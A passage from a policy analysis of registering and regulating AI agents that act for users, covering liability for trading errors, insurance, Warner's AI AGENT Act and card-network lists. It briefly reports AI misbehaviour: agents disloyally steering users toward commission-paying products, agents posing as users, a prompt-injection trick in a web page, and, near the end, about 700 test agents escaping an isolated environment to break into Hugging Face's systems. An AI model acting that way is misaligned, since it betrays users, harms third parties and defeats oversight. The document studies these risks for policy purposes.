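The owners of a removed provider can sell its software to a new company, which applies for registration with directors who have clean records and an agent that behaves exactly as before. Checking the directors will not catch this, so the regulator should also ask applicants where their software came from, and could test the new agent on the tasks the old one failed.

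Suspension or removal should not bar the software from every use. General Motors still uses Cruise's technology in Super Cruise, which assists human drivers. Software that is unfit to drive alone may be useful under supervision, and a model that one filing service instructed badly may work well for a hundred others. Banning the model would punish those others for one provider's conduct.

Foreign providers are harder to deal with. California had a lot of power over Cruise because robotaxis need roads. But Pony.AI, whose permit the DMV had suspended more than once, moved its operations out of California and now runs cars in China. That move at least took its cars off Californian streets, whereas a filing service could move abroad and still serve Californian users the next day.

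If the café owner downloads an openly released model and runs a filing agent on her own laptop, she is both the provider and the client, so the regulator has nobody to remove. Where only her own money is at risk, there is a decent case for leaving her alone, since people are already allowed to prepare their own tax returns, even badly. The tax office can pursue her directly for any false deductions. The regulator should worry more about someone who charges two hundred neighbours to set up such agents, and the ban on unregistered practice can already cover that.

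### Who could refuse an unregistered agent?

A regulator with no power over a provider may still have power over the organizations that the provider's agent deals with. Banks, brokers, card networks, courts and tax offices already check who they are dealing with. Any of them could refuse agents whose provider was not on the register.

Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) reports that some models already allow only registered AI agents to use the relevant payment platforms. These are private arrangements, and a payment company that controls the register could use it to exclude competitors as well as dishonest operators. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests that new rules may also call for retailers to verify an agent's authority before completing a sale.

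Brokers could refuse unregistered agents but currently have little reason to. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains how to connect Claude, ChatGPT and Grok to a customer's account, and invites customers to connect any other AI platform that supports the same technical standard. In *Put institutional power to work*, the company says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents".

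Refusal will work least well in small shops and private sales, where nobody checks, and against agents that work inside the user's browser and appear to be the user. It will probably work best for large or irreversible transactions, because the other side already has reasons to be cautious. A bank that had to refund customers for an agent's mistakes would soon want to know who had built the agent.

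### Who pays when a trading agent errs?

At present, customers usually bear the losses their AI agents cause. Robinhood announced its accounts for AI agents in May 2026. The Information reports that customers had opened more than 70,000 of them by early July, about one for every 400 of the broker's 27.7 million customers. Many of those who opened accounts were experimenting, and some used the agents for research rather than trading.

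Suppose the café owner puts $5,000 into such an account and tells her agent to buy $100 of a certain share whenever the price falls by 2 per cent in a day. The agent misreads this and buys $100 of the share each time the price falls at all. By lunchtime it has spent all $5,000, and the next day the share loses half its value. Under Robinhood's terms she assumes "all risk for trades executed by AI agents", so she bears the $2,500 loss.

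The separate account gives her some protection, because the agent cannot trade with the rest of her savings, although it can read the details of all her Robinhood accounts. She can also have the agent show her each order before placing it. Even if she switches this off, Robinhood treats every investment decision as her own.

A spokesperson told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible for how the agents are built". That doesn't fit well with a customer who connected ChatGPT to her account by following the broker's instructions, because she had no part in building it. Sophie Gerber, who runs an Australian company that handles regulatory reporting, gave Adoni a better argument for holding customers responsible. She said that people who give an agent permission to trade are responsible for what it does, as if they had done it themselves.

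The broker's position is reasonable up to a point. It receives a valid order from a customer's account and cannot know that she meant something else. If it had to refund losing trades, customers could keep the profits from their agents' mistakes and claim back the losses. But this does not explain why the agent's provider, which built the software that misread a plain instruction, should not pay. The provider's terms of service may also limit what she can claim from it.

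A company that supplies both the account and the agent may still try to make the user bear the loss. Robinhood's agreement for employees does this for an agent that Robinhood operates using a model from Anthropic. That agreement covered a confidential test, and the terms for customers may differ. A contract cannot remove every duty, because American securities law voids terms that waive compliance with it. This helps a customer if her broker broke a rule, but not if her agent misunderstood her.

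To divide the loss under British payments law, Pinsent Masons suggests splitting authorisation into two stages. A court or ombudsman would first ask whether the user had authorised the agent to act within certain limits, and then whether the transaction fell within them. If it did not, the company that deployed the AI might bear some responsibility. This would settle a claim over an agent that spent £150 from a £100 budget, but it would not help a user whose agent bought the wrong coffee beans within budget.

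Freshfields looks to the rules for people tricked into sending money to fraudsters. The victim's payment company must refund her in most cases, up to £85,000, and then splits the cost equally with the company that received the payment. She doesn't have to prove which of them was at fault. Because the rule covers only fraud, it fits an agent that falls for a fake shop better than one that misreads an instruction. Agents can also make payments so fast that the total could be very large, so Freshfields suggests that payment companies share the risk with agent developers by contract. If a developer refused, few banks might be willing to accept its agents.

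Whoever pays will need records. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer, told Adoni that a lawsuit may initially depend on whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, including what the user asked for and which version of the agent acted. Good records would also help clients who never noticed an error. A regulator could order a provider to run a year's returns through the corrected agent and repay everyone whose result changed. To do the same for a careless human agent's clients, someone would have to redo all of that agent's work by hand.

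### Insurance, bonds and compensation funds

Making the provider liable does little for the client if the provider cannot pay. Human professionals mostly cover this risk with insurance, which works well when errors are scattered. Software errors can happen all at once, so their average cost can be a poor guide to how much money a bad year will require.

If a provider handles 100 million transactions a year and errors occur independently at a rate of one in 10,000, it will make about 10,000 errors a year. At $200 each, these will cost clients about $2 million. Chance will rarely move the number of errors by more than a few hundred, so an insurer can set a premium with confidence.

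Now suppose that the agent is normally perfect, but that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a bad update that spoils one transaction in 100. The average is the same:

0.01 × (100,000,000 ÷ 100) = 10,000 errors a year

If nothing went wrong in 99 years out of 100 but a million errors occurred in the other, clients would lose $200 million in that one year. An insurer that charged $2 million a year would need a century of premiums to cover that loss. It could spread the risk by insuring many providers, but not if they all ran on the same model and failed together.

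Professional indemnity policies were not designed for a year like that. Liability policies often treat claims with a common cause as a single claim with a single limit, and an English law firm's minimum cover of £2 million or £3 million would be used up almost immediately. Insurance also pays only when the provider is legally liable. A provider whose terms leave all losses with the customer can buy a generous policy that never pays out, so a regulator that makes insurance compulsory must also restrict those terms.

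A surety bond, like the one in Werbach's top tier, avoids some of these problems because the money is there even if the company has vanished, and a regulator can pay it out quickly. However, the sum is fixed. A $5 million bond would cover an ordinary year of scattered errors more than twice over, but only 2.5% of clients' losses from the bad update. A $200 million bond would be enough, but only the largest companies could post one.

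Compensation funds can pay for a rare disaster by charging everyone else in the profession. The SRA's fund can absorb an expected £30 million for PM Law because many solicitors and firms contribute. A fund for shopping agents would have very few contributors. If one of the three agents that dominate Forter's network failed, the other two would have to pay for most of the losses their competitor caused. Such a fund is better suited to covering losses when a small provider disappears with clients' money than when a large one fails.

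These methods work better in layers. A provider could bear the first losses through a bond, an insurer could cover larger ones up to a limit, and a fund could pay clients whom neither covered. None of them would comfortably cover the $200 million year unless the provider were rich, which gives regulators another reason to limit how many clients an untested version can serve.

### What insurers cover and exclude

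Compulsory insurance also requires insurers who will sell it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that for most of AI's expansion, ordinary business policies paid for AI-related losses because nothing excluded them. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Insurers were in the same position with hacking some 20 years earlier, and responded by excluding it from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

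In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. A lawyer told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, probably because they planned to adopt them.

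These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover accidents such as a customer slipping on a wet floor. The café owner's loss from a bad tax return would normally fall under professional liability insurance, but *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through professional policies too. If a human tax agent prepares returns with an AI tool and his insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal, he may have no cover for much of his work without realising it.

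Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on research which found that this omission could lead to disputed claims. A client who waits a year for her money because of such a dispute may see little difference between a policy that excludes AI and one that doesn't mention it.

Cyber insurance will pay for some losses. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), most cyber insurers are clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. QBE, for instance, still covers a conventional cyber incident that AI set off. But most policies require a security event, such as an intruder gaining access, and there may be no such event when an agent wastes a client's money using access she gave it.

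Some in the industry are discussing narrower exclusions for the two kinds of loss that matter most to a register of AI agents. In the first, one model or platform harms many organisations at once, as with the bad update that costs $200 million. In the second, an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, and the wrong boiler could easily be an example.

Claims Journal names Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL as sellers of policies for AI-specific problems, including models that underperform or produce false information. Insurers find these risks hard to price because they have so few past claims to study. Premiums may therefore reflect insurers' caution more than any provider's record, at least for a few years.

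Harbor, a start-up, wants to combine insurance with supervision. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that it has raised $10 million and plans to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk with its own money. An insurer that pays for errors has a stronger reason to find them than an auditor the provider chose and paid. But the insurer's interests still differ from the client's, because it saves money when errors go unnoticed. If an agent steers her to an overpriced grinder and she never makes a claim, the insurer loses nothing.

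## How do the proposed registers of AI agents compare with professional ones?

Australian tax agents and English law firms must carry insurance before they take on clients. The AI AGENT Act, the main bill in the US Congress to create a register of AI agents, has no such requirement. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, without cosponsors (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026).

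The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported in July that the bill was pending before the Senate's commerce committee. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a senator will then have to reintroduce it. The draft and the introduced bill are both 25 pages long, and the firm's account of the introduced bill matches the draft on registration, certification, duties and penalties, so any changes were probably small.

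### A register that opens doors

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) mainly aims to give users' agents access to online platforms. AGENT stands for "Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer". Suppose the café owner wants an independent agent to shop for her on Amazon, which blocks some agents. The bill would let her appoint it as her "custodial user agent". Amazon would then have to let it do whatever she can do on the site, through an interface open to outside agents. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the agent would have to serve her interests.

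The duty to give agents access applies to online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares this duty to a 1968 ruling that made American telephone companies let customers connect their own equipment to the network. She warns that the European Union has had trouble enforcing similar duties against Meta and Apple.

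Professional registers mainly keep people out. Warner's register would also give registered providers a right of access to platforms, much as a qualified advocate has a right to speak in court. That gives providers a good reason to join, which Werbach's voluntary scheme may lack. It also explains why Warner wants a register at all, since someone has to vet providers if platforms must admit them. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives the example of "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app that collected Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

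### Who would have to register

The bill would register providers, not model developers or individual agent instances. Platforms that offer their own agents are providers too. As Goodman explains, a shopper could still choose Amazon's Alexa, but Amazon would have to make sure that Alexa acted in the shopper's interests.

The draft's definition of a provider also includes a user who runs an agent only for herself. The café owner would have to register with the FTC before she could use an openly released model on her laptop to access Amazon's interface. She would then have to take reasonable measures to ensure that her agent was loyal to her.

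The bill would not cover many agents that handle more serious matters. A tax-filing agent deals with the Internal Revenue Service, which is probably not a "consumer-facing" provider of communications, retail or information services in the draft's sense. Robinhood has 27.7 million customers, so an agent that traded only there would not be covered either. The café owner could therefore have a right to a loyal agent for buying a coffee grinder but not for investing her savings.

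An agent might also avoid the bill by hiding that it is an agent. The draft defines a custodial user agent as one that a user has authorised to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Read literally, that excludes an agent that takes over the user's browser and passes itself off as the user. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address such agents and assumes that agents will enter platforms through a separate "door". A provider that disliked the duties could keep having its agents pose as users, which platforms can't reliably detect. The FTC could still pursue the provider for deceiving its users, but only under its existing general powers.

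### Getting onto the list

Under the draft, the FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, and the FTC or an independent certifier would then have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. Agents apparently could start work in the meantime, so a bad one might serve customers for six months before anyone examined it. An Australian tax agent, by contrast, has to wait for the Tax Practitioners Board's approval. The draft does not specify what happens if the FTC misses its deadline.

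The draft also does not specify what the evaluation should involve. The FTC could run paired purchases with and without a commission, or it could only read the form. Reading the form can miss false answers, like that of the Australian agent who answered "No" to a question about his tax debts.

The FTC could also receive too many registrations to examine closely. A few companies provide most shopping agents, and the FTC could examine each company closely. But if 50,000 people who ran their own agents also registered in a year, the FTC and its certifiers would have to evaluate about 200 registrations every working day.

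Certifiers would publish standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and periodically assess agents against them. A provider with a valid certificate would have a "rebuttable presumption" that it complied, so in any dispute the FTC would have to produce evidence that it did not. Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* stresses that the presumption is not an absolute safe harbour.

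The draft would bar certifiers that are owned or controlled by a single provider or platform, or that get most of their revenue from one. This is a weak test of independence, because a certifier that earned a third of its revenue from each of three large providers would pass despite depending heavily on all three. The draft also leaves open who would choose and pay the certifier. In Gujarat, who chose and paid the auditors had a large effect on whether they told the truth.

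### Duties that no contract can remove

The code of conduct is the strongest part of the bill. Under the draft, an agent must:

- protect the user's data, and use it only as far as the service reasonably requires
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense or causing her reasonably foreseeable harm
- follow her directions and reasonable expectations
- act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person
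- keep real-time records of what it does for her, and show them to her on request
- get her express and specific permission before passing her authority to another company's agent

The rule on delegating authority resembles the one for human agents, and it sensibly lets a provider use more copies of its own agent. It would not have prevented the purchase of the wrong boiler, because the shopping agent only asked the catalogue's agent a question and kept the authority to buy.

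Neither a contract nor the user's consent could waive these duties. This would be a large change from current terms of service, and stricter than some professional rules, since a lawyer's client can consent to many conflicts of interest.

The ban on self-dealing has a drafting problem. It forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", but the draft defines that agent as software, which can't benefit from a commission. The wording may be left over from the ACCESS Act, Warner's earlier bill about social media. The Office of Senator Mark Warner says the equivalent agent in that bill was an "entity", such as a company. The law firm DLA Piper reads the ban as also covering providers (*Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents*, 2026). A court would probably agree, but a provider's lawyers would certainly cite the definition.

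In its explanation of the draft, Warner's office accepts "affiliate links", which pay the provider a commission when a user buys, as long as the agent has not put its own interests ahead of the user's. If two products were equally good and cost the same, an agent could therefore choose the one that paid its provider. A human agent would have to disclose such a payment, but the draft has no separate duty to do so, so users would find disloyalty harder to suspect.

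The draft also does little to protect anyone other than the user. An Australian tax agent must act "lawfully" in a client's interests, and an American lawyer may have to correct a client's lie to a court. The draft requires an AI agent to follow the user's directions but sets no similar limit. Other laws would still forbid fraud, and platforms could exclude an agent that repeatedly facilitated it. But an agent that bluffed to get a discount on its user's instructions would apparently comply with the code.

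### Removal and fines

The FTC would have to write rules for deregistering providers that break the duties, but the draft is unclear about whether one violation is enough. One clause allows deregistration if a provider offers an agent that "has violated" a duty, while another attributes an agent's violations to its provider when there is a "pattern or practice" of them. A single mistaken purchase could put a provider at risk under the first clause, but under the second the FTC would have to show that the mistakes were habitual. The second reading seems closer to what Warner's office intended, because its explanation refers to "repeat violations".

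Platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers but would not have to. According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, the FTC could not stop a platform from dealing with a provider that did not meet the standards. A provider would break the law by using the interface after losing its registration, so the platform's refusal would be a second safeguard.

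A platform could also refuse a registered agent that failed its security standards. The platform would have to file those standards with the FTC, explain the refusal, and give the provider time to comply, provisionally set at 14 days in the draft. The provider could then appeal to the FTC, which could order the platform to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence.

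The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when calculating fines. A penalty would have to exceed $320 million to deter the provider that steered users to expensive grinders, or just over $160 per user if it had two million of them. The maximum for breaking an FTC rule was $53,088 per violation in 2025, which comes to about $106 billion for two million users. No court would order that much, but the law would allow a penalty large enough to deter the provider. The FTC would still have to show that the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was against the rules.

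The bill would take effect a year after enactment even if the FTC had not finished writing its regulations. Agents could then owe duties to their users before anyone had decided how a provider loses its registration.

### The bill beside three professional registers

| Feature | Australian tax agents | English solicitors | American brokers | AI AGENT Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Qualifications, experience, fit-and-proper check | Legal qualification, character check | Exams, list of disqualifying events | Leaves to the FTC: may allow self-attestation; evaluation within 180 days |
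| Responsible individual | The agent; a company also needs registered supervisors | The solicitor, and managers for delegated work | The broker and a supervisor at the firm | Lacks: names only the provider |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Compulsory | Bond against theft by staff; FINRA does not require cover for bad advice | Lacks |
| Code of conduct | Has, including duties to the tax system | Has, including duties to the court | Has | Has: loyalty, care, data and records, with no waiver |
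| Graded sanctions | Caution to ten-year ban | Warning to striking off | Fine to permanent bar | Has fines and deregistration; leaves the steps between to the FTC |
| Public disciplinary record | Shows terminations and suspensions | Published decisions | BrokerCheck, including unproven complaints | Lacks; publishes platforms' reports of refused agents |
| Compensation | Claims on the agent's insurance | Insurance and a compensation fund | Arbitration; an industry fund if a firm fails with assets missing | Lacks a fund; the FTC could sue for refunds |

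The bill is strongest on the code and weakest on compensating users. A user could complain to the FTC but would get no new right to sue. The FTC can ask a court to order refunds when a company breaks an FTC rule, but it would have to choose that case. The company would also need the money to pay, and a start-up with none could still meet every condition in the draft.

The draft also doesn't register individuals or test who a provider's directors are, so directors whose company lost its registration could apply again through a new company. The FTC could perhaps add such a test in its regulations.

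Under the draft, the public record would include platforms' reports of the agents they had refused, with personal and commercially sensitive information removed, but the FTC would not have to publish its own findings against providers. A shopper might learn that Amazon had refused an agent, but not that the FTC had found the same agent steering its users. BrokerCheck also publishes unproven allegations, but most of those come from customers and employers, whereas a platform that reports an agent might sell a competing one.

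### Auditing an agent's loyalty

Goodman mainly criticizes the bill for assuming technology that does not exist. She thinks it calls for reliable records of what an agent did and why, but models' explanations of their reasoning are not reliable. When many agents work together, it may also be impossible to trace a bad result to the one responsible.

The draft is a little less demanding than that. It requires records of an agent's actions, not its reasons, and a provider can log that its agent opened four pages and bought the $480 grinder. It is harder for the FTC to decide whether the purchase was disloyal. Goodman explains that shoppers have mixed and sometimes conflicting wishes about price, quality, status and ethics, which an agent has to guess. An honest wrong guess may look much the same as favouritism.

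In a single purchase, an honest mistake may well be impossible to tell from disloyalty. Over thousands of purchases the difference should show, because honest mistakes would not be correlated with commissions. Paired purchases would reveal such a correlation without anyone reading the model's reasoning. They would not catch every kind of disloyalty, but they answer much of the objection. Goodman herself thinks the bill is premature but not fatally so, provided that the government has the capacity to advance auditing methods. The draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to find or write standards for verifying agents, revoking their permissions and recording their actions, but does not require it to do the same for measuring loyalty.

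### The hotel that cost too much

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The proposed law does not settle when an agent's booking legally binds her, or whether she, the hotel, the booking platform or the agent's provider should bear the loss. It leaves the same questions open if a seller hides instructions in a web page that trick the agent into buying, an attack known as prompt injection.

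The draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to develop proposals on harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake". The group's remit leaves out harm to users. Biometric Update reports that Warner separately wrote to the Treasury Secretary to ask how existing law allocates liability when agents make mistakes, and what protection consumers would have.

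There is a case for leaving the question to payments law, which already divides losses between customers and banks. The bill would also help the hotel guest indirectly. If she sued under state law, a court might judge the provider's conduct against the federal duties, and the ban on waivers should make it harder for the provider to rely on its terms of service. But she would need a lawyer to test these arguments, and only the price of a hotel room would be at stake.

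### A regulator the President can dismiss

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman argues that the FTC is now more political, and that some parts of the bill, especially registration, may assume the agency is more independent than it is.

This criticism is more serious for AI agents than for tax agents. Governments have little interest in any single tax agent. A register of AI agents would include a few very large companies, and deregistration could shut one of them out of every major platform. A President who disliked such a company might be able to change how its agent chose news subscriptions or handled political donations just by threatening an investigation.

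The FTC would have to identify a breach of the listed duties, and courts can overturn arbitrary decisions, but "reasonably foreseeable harm" is broad enough to cover a lot of conduct. The draft also gives providers better protection against a platform such as Amazon than against the FTC. It spells out notice, time to comply and an appeal for providers that a platform refuses, but leaves the procedure for deregistration to the FTC's own rules.

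Independent certifiers could spread some of this power, but the FTC would decide which certifiers to recognise. A separate tribunal, like those that hear cases against solicitors and Australian tax agents, would be a stronger safeguard.

### What registration would cost a start-up

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026) promises that start-ups will compete "on equal terms" with the largest technology companies. The draft exempts small platforms but not small providers, so a three-person company would have to keep the same records and meet the same duties as Meta. Certification would be legally optional, but if all large providers had certificates, users and platforms might soon expect one. Friedman predicted that trades would turn certification into licensing in much this way.

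Biometric Update says platforms might use security as a pretext for excluding rivals. A platform could keep an agent out while its provider tried to meet the standards, and the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal. A two-month dispute would do little harm to Amazon, but it might put a start-up out of business if most of its customers shop there.

However, a small provider that Amazon blocks today has no comparable right of access. Self-attestation should be cheap, platforms' fees would have to be proportional to the cost and risk of access, and fines counted per user would be smaller for a company with few users. On balance, the bill would probably help an independent shopping agent whose provider could afford to wait out a dispute.

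The data rules may also help small firms by removing an advantage of companies with large advertising businesses. They would bar providers from basing behavioural advertising on what an agent learns, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects this to push the industry towards subscriptions and flat fees. But a company like Meta can afford to give its agent away for longer than a start-up can.

### Lists kept by card networks

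Private companies have introduced their own schemes for approving AI agents without waiting for Congress. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which requires an AI agent to be registered and verified before it can pay on a customer's behalf. Visa followed in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets shops recognise Visa-approved agents by checking a digital signature. In both schemes, the card network decides whom to admit.

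These lists mainly establish that an agent is genuine and has permission to pay. The networks have good reason to check this, because fraud makes shops and banks wary of accepting agents. They have much less reason to check whether an agent is loyal to its client, since a network that takes a percentage of each sale earns slightly more when the agent buys the $480 grinder instead of the $400 one.

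If a card network refuses a provider, the provider has to rely on its contract with the network or on competition law. Appealing to the FTC under the bill might not help, because that appeal covers consumer-facing platforms, and card networks deal with most cardholders through banks. A provider could therefore win access to Amazon and still have trouble paying there. The private lists have the advantage of speed over a public register. A network can stop an agent's payments within minutes, whereas a regulator normally has to give notice and reasons first.

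### Other bills in Congress

Warner's legislative package also includes the Secure AI Development Act, which would create a public registry of the most advanced AI models and require testing before their release. This is a developers' register of the kind Hadfield treats separately, and it would contain no information about how a company had set up its shopping agent.

Other lawmakers are more concerned with agents that attack strangers than with agents that fail their clients. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the incident that prompted much of this concern. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The AI AGENT Act's duties would not have applied to these agents because they were not acting for any consumer, although Warner cited the incident when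 he introduced the bill.

In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the bill is meant to set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. It would help an organisation find such agents, but it would not create a register of agents allowed to serve clients.

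Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has concentrated on liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he used a Senate hearing on 30 September to promote a forthcoming bill that would make technology companies liable for their agents' attacks. The bill would help a company like Hugging Face more than a café owner whose agent had overpaid for a grinder. Hawley also cosponsored the 2025 version of Warner's ACCESS Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1634* (2025), so there may be some Republican support for giving users independent agents.
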